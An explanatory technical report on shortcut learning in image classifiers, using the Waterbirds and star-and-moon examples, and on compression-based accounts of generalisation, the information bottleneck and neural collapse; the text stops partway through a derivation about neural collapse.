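# How image classifiers generalise by compression, and the shortcut features they learn

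## What a classifier learns, and two ways of testing it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most current ones are neural networks. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets their rules by adjusting millions of numbers until the program's labels match the ones people gave to a collection of example pictures. A network that large could memorise every example, but it usually learns something more general, which also labels new pictures correctly as long as they come from the same source. When the source changes, accuracy can drop sharply, often because the network relied on something other than the intended object, such as the grass under the cows. Researchers call this reliance shortcut learning.

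### From pixels to a label

The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network passes these through a series of layers, with each layer's results going on to the next. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. In a convolutional network, long the usual kind for images, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it processes an edge in the top left corner the same way as an edge in the centre.

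The list of numbers that a layer computes for an image is that layer's representation of the image. The final layer turns the last representation, $h$, into one score per class by a weighted sum, $s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The program returns the class with the highest probability.

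Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct label and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the network gave to that label. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits needed to write down the correct label for someone who already has the image and the network. The loss is about 0.014 bits when the correct label gets a probability of 0.99, one bit when it gets 0.5, and 6.6 bits when a confident mistake leaves it only 0.01. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) builds on this interpretation of the loss.

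Gradient descent then lowers the loss. The procedure works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges all the weights a little in the helpful direction. In symbols, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of images rather than the whole collection. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, means doing this for the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

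$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This formula contains no description of a bird or a cow, so a classifier can lower the average by using any property of the image that predicts the label, whether or not that property belongs to the object. The formula also counts every image equally, so a kind of image that makes up one per cent of the collection supplies one per cent of the terms in the average.

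The formula also doesn't determine which weights training will reach, because many different settings can bring the average close to zero. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists four factors that together determine this: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. Their joint effect is the inductive bias, the set of assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others.

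### The Waterbirds dataset

In real photographs, birds and backgrounds come together, so it is hard to tell which one a classifier relied on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, got around this by composing their own images. They started from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which gives the species and exact outline of the bird in each photograph. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water or land scene from the Places collection. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

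The task's designers want the classifier to use the bird's body, so that is the intended feature. The background is the shortcut feature, an unintended feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it once birds and backgrounds no longer go together. The statistical link between background and label is a spurious correlation, and a network learns a shortcut when it uses that link.

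Two kinds of bird on two kinds of background make four groups, a group being all the images that share both a label and a value of the shortcut feature. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, list their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
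| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Only the training column is lopsided. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation and test sets because a test set with the training proportions would have contained too few waterbirds on land for a reliable measurement. *AIM* (2025) describes a harder version of the dataset in which bird and background match in 100% of the training images, so a perfect bird detector and a perfect background detector give the same answer on every training example.

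### Two tests, two verdicts

An in-distribution test uses new images from the same source as the training images. Researchers usually create one by shuffling a collection and setting part of it aside before training. An out-of-distribution test uses images from a source that has changed in some way, for instance one where half the waterbirds stand in a forest.

The balanced Waterbirds test set can serve for both tests, provided the accuracy on each group is known. Sagawa and colleagues calculated the in-distribution score by averaging the four group accuracies, weighted by their training proportions: 73.0% for landbirds on land, 22.0% for waterbirds on water, 3.8% for landbirds on water and 1.2% for waterbirds on land. For the other test they used worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. They applied both measures to ResNet-50, a widely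 used convolutional network with 50 layers, starting from weights already trained on other photographs. The first row below gives scores for the rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird", which were calculated by simple arithmetic rather than measured on a network.

| Accuracy (%) | Training images | In-distribution test | Worst group in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0 |
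| ResNet-50, one pass over the training set | 86.2 | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-50, 300 passes | 100.0 | 97.3 | 60.0 |

A score of 97.3% is only 2.3 points higher than that of a rule that uses no information about the bird. After one pass, the network is hard to tell from that rule. After 300 passes it is clearly better than the rule, since it labels 60% of the worst group correctly, but random guessing between the two possible answers would get 50%.

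The average hides the failure because it weights each group by its size, and the group with 60% accuracy must be one of the two rare ones. Errors on 40% of the waterbirds on water would alone have lowered the average by 8.8 points, but it is only 2.7 points below 100%. If the group is the waterbirds on land, its errors lower the average by less than half a point. A network that misclassified every waterbird on land could still score close to 99%.

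How far the worst group falls behind depends a good deal on the run. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, trained the same type of network three times with the hyperparameters of the 2019 study and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, against 90.8% over all groups. The gap is still there seven years on, but a worst-group figure from a single run deserves a margin of several points. (Other training methods raise it considerably, mostly by using knowledge of the groups.)

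Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on overall accuracy for any mix of the four groups of birds and backgrounds. If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the images, the overall accuracy is $\sum_g q_g \, \mathrm{Acc}_g$, and a weighted average is never below its smallest value. The bound does not cover changes that the four groups do not describe, such as a bird in a desert, a blurred photograph or a species that is missing from the collection.

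### Rules that fit, rules that pass and the rule people wanted

The two tests correspond to a classification of decision rules that Geirhos and colleagues illustrated with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network labelled new pictures with the same arrangement well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify objects by their location instead of their appearance.

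Most of the rules one could write down for this problem do not fit the training pictures. For example, "star if there is a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too. Some of the rules that do fit work only on the training pictures, which is called overfitting. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores every training picture with its label and cannot label a new one. A smaller set of rules fits the training pictures and also passes the in-distribution test. For the stars and moons, this set includes at least three rules, which classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The rules based on location and white pixels are shortcuts. Only the shape rule is the intended one, and it keeps working when location and size change.

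In-distribution accuracy cannot separate these three rules, however many test pictures one collects. A test that changes a property of the pictures can, but it only detects reliance on that property. If the objects move but keep their size, the location rule fails while the pixel-counting rule still passes, so someone who saw only that test might conclude that a pixel-counting network had learned shape. Waterbirds has the same limit because its groups only reveal reliance on the background.

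A trained network may also fit more than one of these descriptions. The background rule mislabels 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). After 300 passes through the training data, ResNet-50 labels all 240 correctly, but it mislabels 40% of the new images in its worst group. It has most likely learned a good deal about backgrounds, something about the birds themselves, and some details of individual training images that don't help it label new ones.

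### A shortcut is relative to a purpose

Nothing in the training data identifies which rule is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues write that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations. Suppose someone had assembled the same 4,795 images to train a program that sorts photographs by habitat, and had used the type of bird as a stand-in for a habitat label. The background would then be the intended feature and the bird would be the shortcut, even though the images and labels were the same. The background is still useful evidence of the type of bird, because ducks do spend their time on water, and many shortcuts start from natural relationships of this kind. Relying on it becomes a problem when the classifier has to identify a duck on land.

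This makes the concept awkward to formalise. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. It proposes calling one feature a shortcut with respect to another if the model wrongly relies more on the first, judged by its answers on images where the two conflict. Someone still has to decide which answer on such an image is wrong.

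The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language companion to the 2020 paper, concludes that since location and shape both solve the star-and-moon training set, there is no reason to expect a network to favour shape. That is right as far as the data go, but the data also give no reason to favour location over a lookup table, and the network did not become a lookup table. Architecture, loss and optimisation must have influenced which solution it learned, and they seem to have favoured rules that are short to state. "Top right or bottom left means star" is far shorter than a list of every training picture, which would explain why the network copes with new pictures from the same source. It may also be simpler, for that network, than a description of a star's shape, which would explain why the network fails when the stars move.

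Marty and colleagues call this preference, known as simplicity bias, "a double-edged sword" because it can rule out needlessly complicated rules but can also favour shortcuts. The rest of this report covers whether a single preference for simple rules explains both the success and the failure, and what determines which simple rule a network learns when several are available.

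## Why a rule that can be compressed should work on new images

A network that learns the background rule on Waterbirds could have memorised all 4,795 labels instead. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much networks can memorise. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result without changing any settings. The table gives their figures for a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, and for a simpler network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer.

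| Network | Weights | Training labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Fully connected | 1.74 million | true | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected | 1.74 million | random | 100.0 | 10.48 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on the test images than random guessing, which gets 10%, so they had learned nothing that carried over to new images. Yet fitting those labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

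Older theories of generalisation start from capacity, which is how flexibly a whole set of functions can fit arbitrary labels. Capacity can't explain the difference between the first two rows, because the network is the same in both. Nor can the explanation be that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions the network could compute, because training would then have failed to fit the random labels (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*). Standard precautions against overfitting don't explain the difference either. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, together raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

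That leaves the particular function that training produced. One difference between the functions in the first two rows is the number of bits needed to write them down.

### Counting the bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed general-purpose computer. A very short program can print a million repetitions of "01", but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to copy them out. No algorithm can calculate this length for every string, so in practice people encode the string with an explicit code and count the bits, which gives an upper limit.

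Random labels are like the coin tosses. With ten classes, each label takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives a short counting proof that no code does noticeably better when the labels are random, even if it uses the images. There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so programs much shorter than 166,000 bits can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible label lists. The chance that any program saves more than 21 bits is below one in a million. Anyone with the images and a network that has memorised the random labels could recover the labels, so the network must also take about 166,000 bits to describe.

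True labels leave more room for saving. A two-part code first writes down a model with weights $\theta$, at a cost of $L(\theta)$ bits, and then the labels with the model's help:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The second term is the cross-entropy loss, added up over the training set. The total is the description length of the labels, model included. For the Waterbirds training set, writing out the labels at one bit each takes 4,795 bits. The alternative is to write down the background rule and then list its 240 exceptions, and the list takes about 1,400 bits. This is a saving as long as the rule itself fits into fewer than about 3,400 bits. (A rule about the bird's body would shorten the list but might take longer to state, a trade-off that Marty and colleagues use to predict which feature a network learns.)

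### From few bits to few errors

A short description limits how much of a rule's accuracy on the training images can be due to luck. Let $E_{\text{train}}(h)$ be the share of training images that rule $h$ mislabels, and let $E(h)$ be the share it would mislabel over the whole source. An in-distribution test estimates $E(h)$.

Take first a single rule that someone wrote down before seeing any data. If the $n$ training images are independent draws from the source, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a misleading sample:

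$$P\big(E(h) - E_{\text{train}}(h) > \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Training, however, picks its rule after seeing the data, and among enough candidates some will fit by accident. But there are at most $2^L$ rules with descriptions of $L$ bits. Allow each of them a failure probability of $\delta / 2^L$, and the chance that even one of them misleads is at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta/2^L$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the Occam bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule of $L$ bits satisfies

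$$E(h) - E_{\text{train}}(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The same argument covers rules of all lengths at once if no codeword is the beginning of another, because the shares $2^{-L}$ then add up to at most one.

For 50,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, a rule of 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.08, or eight percentage points, and a rule of 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.26. For a table of random labels, at 166,000 bits, the formula gives 1.07. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rightly gives no guarantee for a network that memorises its training labels.

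The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a network with a million weights counts as a 1,000-bit rule if someone can encode it in 1,000 bits. The only condition is that people choose the code before they see the training labels. Otherwise they could give a lookup table of those labels a one-bit name, and the formula would wrongly imply that the table generalises.

### Compressing real networks

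At 32 bits per weight, the Inception network in the table takes 53 million bits, so the bound gives no useful guarantee until somebody compresses the network. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, were the first to get a meaningful guarantee for a network of practical size. They guaranteed an error of at most 96.5% on ImageNet, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, and called their bounds "far from tight".

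Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, did better by making the network compressible during training. They started from random weights $\theta_0$ and allowed only changes of the form $\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$, where $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$, so only $w$ has to go into the description. They rounded the entries of $w$ to a few learned values and gave the common values shorter codewords. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the compressed network took up 0.38 kilobytes and had a guaranteed error of at most 11.6%, at 95% confidence. For CIFAR-10, the guaranteed error was at most 58.2%, while the best earlier method of this kind gave about 90%, no better than guessing.

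An error limit of 58.2% is of little practical use when good networks get more than nine in ten of these images right. But the bounds do capture how damaging the data changes performance. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one when each had 500,000 weights, in line with its better test accuracy. When Lotfi and colleagues scrambled the positions of the pixels, the convolutional network lost this advantage. When they shuffled the labels, no network that fitted the data could be compressed to a smaller size than the data, and every bound rose to 100%. Capacity could not explain this difference between true and random labels.

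They also report a much lower figure for CIFAR-10, 16.6%, but give it less weight. They got it by training a network on part of the data and describing the final network as a change from that one. The starting network is already accurate, so the bound amounts to little more than checking that network on held-out images. Two other limitations apply to the main results too. The guarantee covers the compressed network, not the ordinary one people would use, and it favours smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better in practice.

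Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt that a tight bound explains much. They test whether measures of generalisation rise and fall with the real error when the data or the training settings change, and many don't. One of the most respected measures gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, although each is much harder for networks to classify than the one before. They count compression bounds, the tightest available, among the failures. This is a good reason not to judge how well we understand generalisation by the size of a bound, though the inequality itself still holds.

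### Sending a network without writing it down

Compressing weights after ordinary training works badly. Blier and Ollivier calculated that a published method of this kind needed more than 14 million bits for a good CIFAR-10 network, over 80 times as many as it takes to write out the labels. They got much shorter descriptions from the prequential code (short for "predictive sequential"), which does not include the weights.

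Suppose Alice and Bob both have the same eight bird photographs but only Alice has the labels. They agree beforehand on a network, its starting weights, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first two labels at one bit each. Both now train the network on those two examples, and because they follow the same procedure they get the same weights. Alice uses this network's predictions to encode the next two labels, which costs little where the network gives the correct label a high probability. Then both retrain on all four, and so on. With invented probabilities, the costs might be:

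| Labels sent | Network trained on | Probability of each correct label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | nothing | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 4 | labels 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 1.47 |
| 5 to 8 | labels 1 to 4 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Total | | | 4.08 |

Bob has now received all eight labels in 4.08 bits instead of eight. He can also train on all eight and end up with Alice's final network. If that network gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, sending the labels to someone who already had it would take only 0.12 bits. The difference, just under four bits, is the regret, which estimates the network's description length. Marty and colleagues describe the regret as the area between the curve and the final loss on a graph of bits per label against labels seen so far. If the labels had been random, each new one would have taken a bit or more on average, however well the final network fitted them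 all.

Blier and Ollivier's best network encoded all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits, 27% of the number needed to write them out, and reached 93% test accuracy. On MNIST, the labels took 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. A large network predicts poorly after only a few examples, so the first labels take many bits to encode. On CIFAR-10, the total code length fell below that of writing out the labels only after about 5,000 images.

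These lengths depend on the training procedure as well as the network. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore treat the total as the information content of a dataset "relative to a learning algorithm". Using the total to explain generalisation is also somewhat circular. The code is short because the network, at each stage, predicts labels it has not yet seen, which is already generalisation. Blier and Ollivier make the same point. Their result does, however, rule out the idea that networks with millions of weights are too big to compress their data.

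### The regret bound

Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the message must contain a description of the final network, since Bob ends up with it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, turned this into a theorem. Write $L_{\text{preq}}$ for the prequential code length and $\hat L$ for the cost of the same labels under the final network, so that the regret is $R = L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L$. Keep the training images fixed and let the labels vary as they would in the source. The training procedure then produces different weights with different probabilities, $T(\theta \mid x)$, and an ideal code for those weights spends $-\log_2 T(\theta \mid x)$ bits on each outcome. For a procedure with a fixed random seed, the theorem states that

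$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 T(\theta \mid x)\big]$$

The average description length of the trained weights is therefore at most the average regret. Yang and colleagues use this length in a bound related to the Occam bound, and get a limit on test error that depends on the training procedure only through its regret.

The theorem assumes that weights have finite precision, and its guarantee covers only a fixed pool of images split at random into training and test sets, not the source as a whole. Its main assumption is that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as they have among all the label lists that could have led to the same weights. This fails when a network fits its data badly, and also when the weights determine the labels almost uniquely. Nobody can check the assumption directly for a real network, but it looks doubtful for ordinary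 32-bit weights, since changing one label would usually change the weights at least slightly. Even without this assumption, the inequality holds if the whole of $L_{\text{preq}}$ replaces the regret, and the two quantities are close when the final network fits its data almost perfectly.

A bigger problem is that the guarantee is very loose, because at 95% confidence it multiplies the regret by 40. If the regret is near the 45,300 bits of the CIFAR-10 code above, it guarantees only about 36 bits per training image, which is too many to rule out any error rate.

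Yang and colleagues tested whether regret rises and falls with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. They trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed, and sent the labels in up to 40 blocks of growing size. Among the networks that fitted their training data reasonably well, the correlation between regret and gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. For an earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data, the correlation was only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. Across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations between regret and gap were at least 0.9. Three CIFAR-100 networks had a negative regret, which is impossible for a description length, and all three had fitted less than a quarter of their training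 images.

Part of this correlation is built in, because each block of labels acts as a small test set for the network trained on the earlier blocks. A procedure that predicts the next block badly will probably do badly on the official test images too. Regret is useful for estimating generalisation without separate test data, but the correlations overstate how strongly the experiment supports the claim that short descriptions cause good generalisation.

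### Is it still Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent accounts of deep learning have changed what this advice means. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a set of rules. A set with low capacity cannot fit arbitrary labels, and a theorem links low capacity to a small gap between training and test error. The recent accounts call an individual network simple because its weights are small, its function is smooth or its description is short. Sterkenburg and colleagues write that no comparable theorem exists for this kind of simplicity, and that using the familiar word "simple" obscures a substantial assumption about the world.

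The derivation of the Occam bound partly supports them. It relies only on there being few short rules, and doesn't require those rules to be simple in any ordinary sense. The bound would hold equally well if someone gave the short codewords to a thousand bizarre rules.

Kolmogorov complexity still depends on the choice of computer. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching between two computers changes every complexity by at most a constant. But *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) stresses that this constant has no upper limit across pairs of computers. The complexity of one particular string, such as the labels of CIFAR-10, can therefore differ by any amount depending on which computers are compared. Choosing a code in advance amounts to betting on which rules will be useful.

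Defenders of the simplicity account accept that it assumes real data is structured, and argue that this is a good assumption. Goldblum and colleagues (2024) hold that real data and neural networks are both biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Wilson (2025) builds on that work and reproduces the results of the random-label experiment with three ingredients: a flexible set of functions, a loss that penalises a poor fit, and a bias towards the simpler of the functions that fit. Both also co-wrote the 2022 paper on compression bounds, which rest on the same idea that real datasets contain a great deal of structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this assumption is what needs defending. The structure might come from the world, from how people collect and label data, or from something specific to photographs.

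The two sides are closer than they sound. Once somebody has a short rule that fits the training labels, the Occam bound applies to it whether or not the world is simple. An assumption enters only when one expects such a rule to exist, and for a given dataset one can go and look, as Lotfi and colleagues did with true and shuffled labels. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that something is missing. The bound gives no reason why ordinary training, which doesn't count bits, should end up at a short rule when a long one would fit equally well. Lotfi and colleagues got their short networks by restricting the search. (Another line of work looks for compression in a network's representations instead of its weights.)

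### The same source

All of these guarantees also assume that the new images come from the same source as the training images. The dispute over Occam's razor does not concern this assumption. The derivation above used it in the first step, with Hoeffding's inequality. It is the assumption that matters most for shortcut learning.

Suppose a code can express the Waterbirds background rule in 1,000 bits. The rule mislabels 5% of the 4,795 training images, and the Occam bound adds 27 percentage points, so the rule's error on new images from the same source is at most 32%. Its actual error is 5%, well below that limit, even though the rule mislabels every waterbird on land.

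The bound can even be lower for the shortcut than for a rule about the bird itself. In the version of the dataset where bird and background always match, the background rule and a rule about the bird's body both fit every training image. If the background rule takes 1,000 bits to encode and the bird rule takes 10,000, the bound guarantees error rates of at most 27% and 85% respectively.

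## How a network merges the images of one class

A network trained on Waterbirds receives 150,528 numbers for each photograph and has to return one of two labels. By the last layer, it must have discarded nearly everything that distinguishes one picture of a puffin from another.

Ordinary layers can discard differences between images of one class. A weighted sum stays the same when changes in its inputs cancel out, so images of a puffin and a mallard get the same representation if they differ only in ways that the next layer's weights cancel. The non-linear step also removes differences, because it turns both −0.1 and −50 into zero. Once two images have the same representation, no later layer can separate them, so information about the image can only shrink or stay constant from layer to layer.

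In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of its input each layer loses. They took small patches of a layer's input from 40,000 photographs, fitted a linear formula that reconstructs each patch from the layer's output, and tested it on 8,000 other photographs. In seven of nine convolutional networks, the formula recovered about 100% of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last. Layers with random weights also lost detail, and the gap between trained and random weights varied by architecture. Much of the loss therefore comes from reducing many numbers to fewer. But random weights don't depend on the labels, so only training can make a network lose the differences within a class and keep those between classes.

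### Compressing the image and compressing the rule

Merging the images of one class is a different kind of compression from shortening the description of the model. A network that has memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 takes about 166,000 bits to describe, but it could still map every image to one of ten points, in which case its last representation would hold at most 3.32 bits about each image. A program that copies its input has a very short description but discards no information.

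So evidence that a network compresses images isn't evidence that it has learned a short rule or will generalise. Two lines of research have tried to connect compressed representations with generalisation, one by counting bits and the other by measuring distances.

### The information bottleneck

The entropy $H(Y)$ of a label is the average number of bits needed to write it down. Mutual information is the number of those bits that another quantity saves:

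$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of the images show waterbirds, which gives the label an entropy of 0.78 bits. Knowing the background reduces this to 0.24 bits on average, so the mutual information between background and label is 0.54 bits.

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a definition of a good summary. The summary $Z$ of an image $X$ should keep what predicts the label $Y$ and drop the rest, which means minimising

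$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of losing information about the label. Since the network computes $Z$ from the image alone, the first term splits into a useful and a superfluous part, $I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y)$. A summary that records only the background of a Waterbirds image has 0.54 useful bits and 0.29 superfluous ones. A summary that records only the type of bird has 0.78 useful bits and no superfluous ones, so it wins at any value of $\beta$.

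In the version of the dataset where bird and background always match, however, the information bottleneck gives no reason to prefer either summary. One may be easier to compute, but mutual information doesn't depend on that, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) acknowledge in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Description length could still favour the background.

### Two phases, or an effect of the measurement

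Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the information bottleneck to describe how networks learn. They trained small fully connected networks, with at most 12 units per layer, to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. Each unit applied tanh, a function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into. They repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points.

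Training seemed to have two phases. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. For thousands of passes after that, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase to the randomness of training on small batches, which shifts the weights around once the error is low, and they believed it was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting".

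In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same curves. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the now standard step that sets negative results to zero, information about the input rose throughout training. Larger networks trained on MNIST digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU, using a different estimator.

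They traced the effect to the bins, using a model with a single tanh unit. While its weight is small, the unit's outputs spread over many bins. As the weight grows, nearly all the outputs move close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins, so the estimated mutual information drops to about one bit. The outputs inside a bin still differ, but the estimate doesn't count those differences. Without bins or added noise, the true mutual information is usually infinite, because a network with no randomness turns a continuous input into an output with infinitely many digits. The measured curve therefore depends on which bins or noise the researcher chooses.

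Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the other two claims. When they computed every training step from the whole training set, which removes the randomness, the tanh networks compressed just as much. Compression and generalisation also did not always occur together, since tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed their inputs but still overfitted, and ReLU networks generalised without compressing.

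Another experiment by Saxe and colleagues is more favourable to the underlying idea. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's total information about the input didn't fall, but its information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell. This happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase. A network can therefore discard irrelevant information without reducing its total information about the input.

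### What is left of the theory

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, asked whether compressed representations guarantee anything about new images. An earlier conjecture limited the gap between training and test error by a formula in which only $I(X;Z)$ measured complexity. It fails because the layers that compute $Z$ have themselves learned from the training images. The memorising network described above is such a case, with a tiny $I(X;Z)$ and useless predictions. Their corrected bound adds a term for this. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it grows as

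$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z \mid Y) + I(\phi;S)}{n}}$$

where $\phi$ stands for the layers that compute the representation, $S$ for the training set and $n$ for its size. The term $I(\phi;S)$ measures how much those layers have absorbed from the particular training examples, and it is large for a lookup table. Compression of the image therefore helps only in combination with a limit on the rule, much like the limits on description length. In their experiments, estimates of these terms predicted the generalisation gap well, but they call controlling the bottleneck "not the only or necessary way" to control the error.

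*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tries to recover the two phases by measuring a different quantity, based on synergy, the information that several inputs give only in combination. For example, if an output is 1 exactly when two binary inputs differ, neither input alone reveals anything about it, but together they determine it. The new measure showed a compression phase with five activation functions, including tanh and ReLU. In the same experiments, the original measure showed one only with tanh, which supports the finding of Saxe and colleagues. The new compression phase doesn't support the old claim, because that claim was about the original measure. The paper also still uses bins, since better estimators would be too slow to run throughout training.

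Other groups have reported compression in ReLU networks using the original quantity. Spiridonov and colleagues describe these conflicting results and cite a review which found that they depend heavily on the choice of estimator. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) still lists estimation in high dimensions as a significant practical problem. The two-phase account has therefore failed as a general law of training. The narrower idea that networks drop irrelevant information has better support, but researchers have not agreed on a measurement of it for large image networks.

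### Neural collapse

Distances between representations are much easier to measure than mutual information. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a pattern that appears when training continues after a network has fitted nearly all its training images. They called it neural collapse. Let $h_i$ be the last-layer representation of training image $i$, $\mu_c$ the average representation of class $c$, $\mu$ the average of the $K$ class averages, and $m_c = \mu_c - \mu$ the direction of class $c$ from the centre. As before, the final layer gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. Neural collapse has four properties:

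1. The images of each class gather at one point, so $h_i \to \mu_c$ for every image $i$ in class $c$.
2. The class directions have equal lengths and meet at equal angles, with $\cos(m_c, m_k) \to -\frac{1}{K-1}$ for any two different classes.
3. The final layer's weights point in the class directions, so $\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c \rVert} \to \frac{m_c}{\lVert m_c \rVert}$.
4. The network picks the class whose average is nearest, so $\arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$.

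The value of the cosine follows from the symmetry. Scale the $K$ class directions to length one and call them $u_1, \dots, u_K$. They add up to zero because $\mu$ is their centre. If every pair has the same cosine $\rho$, then

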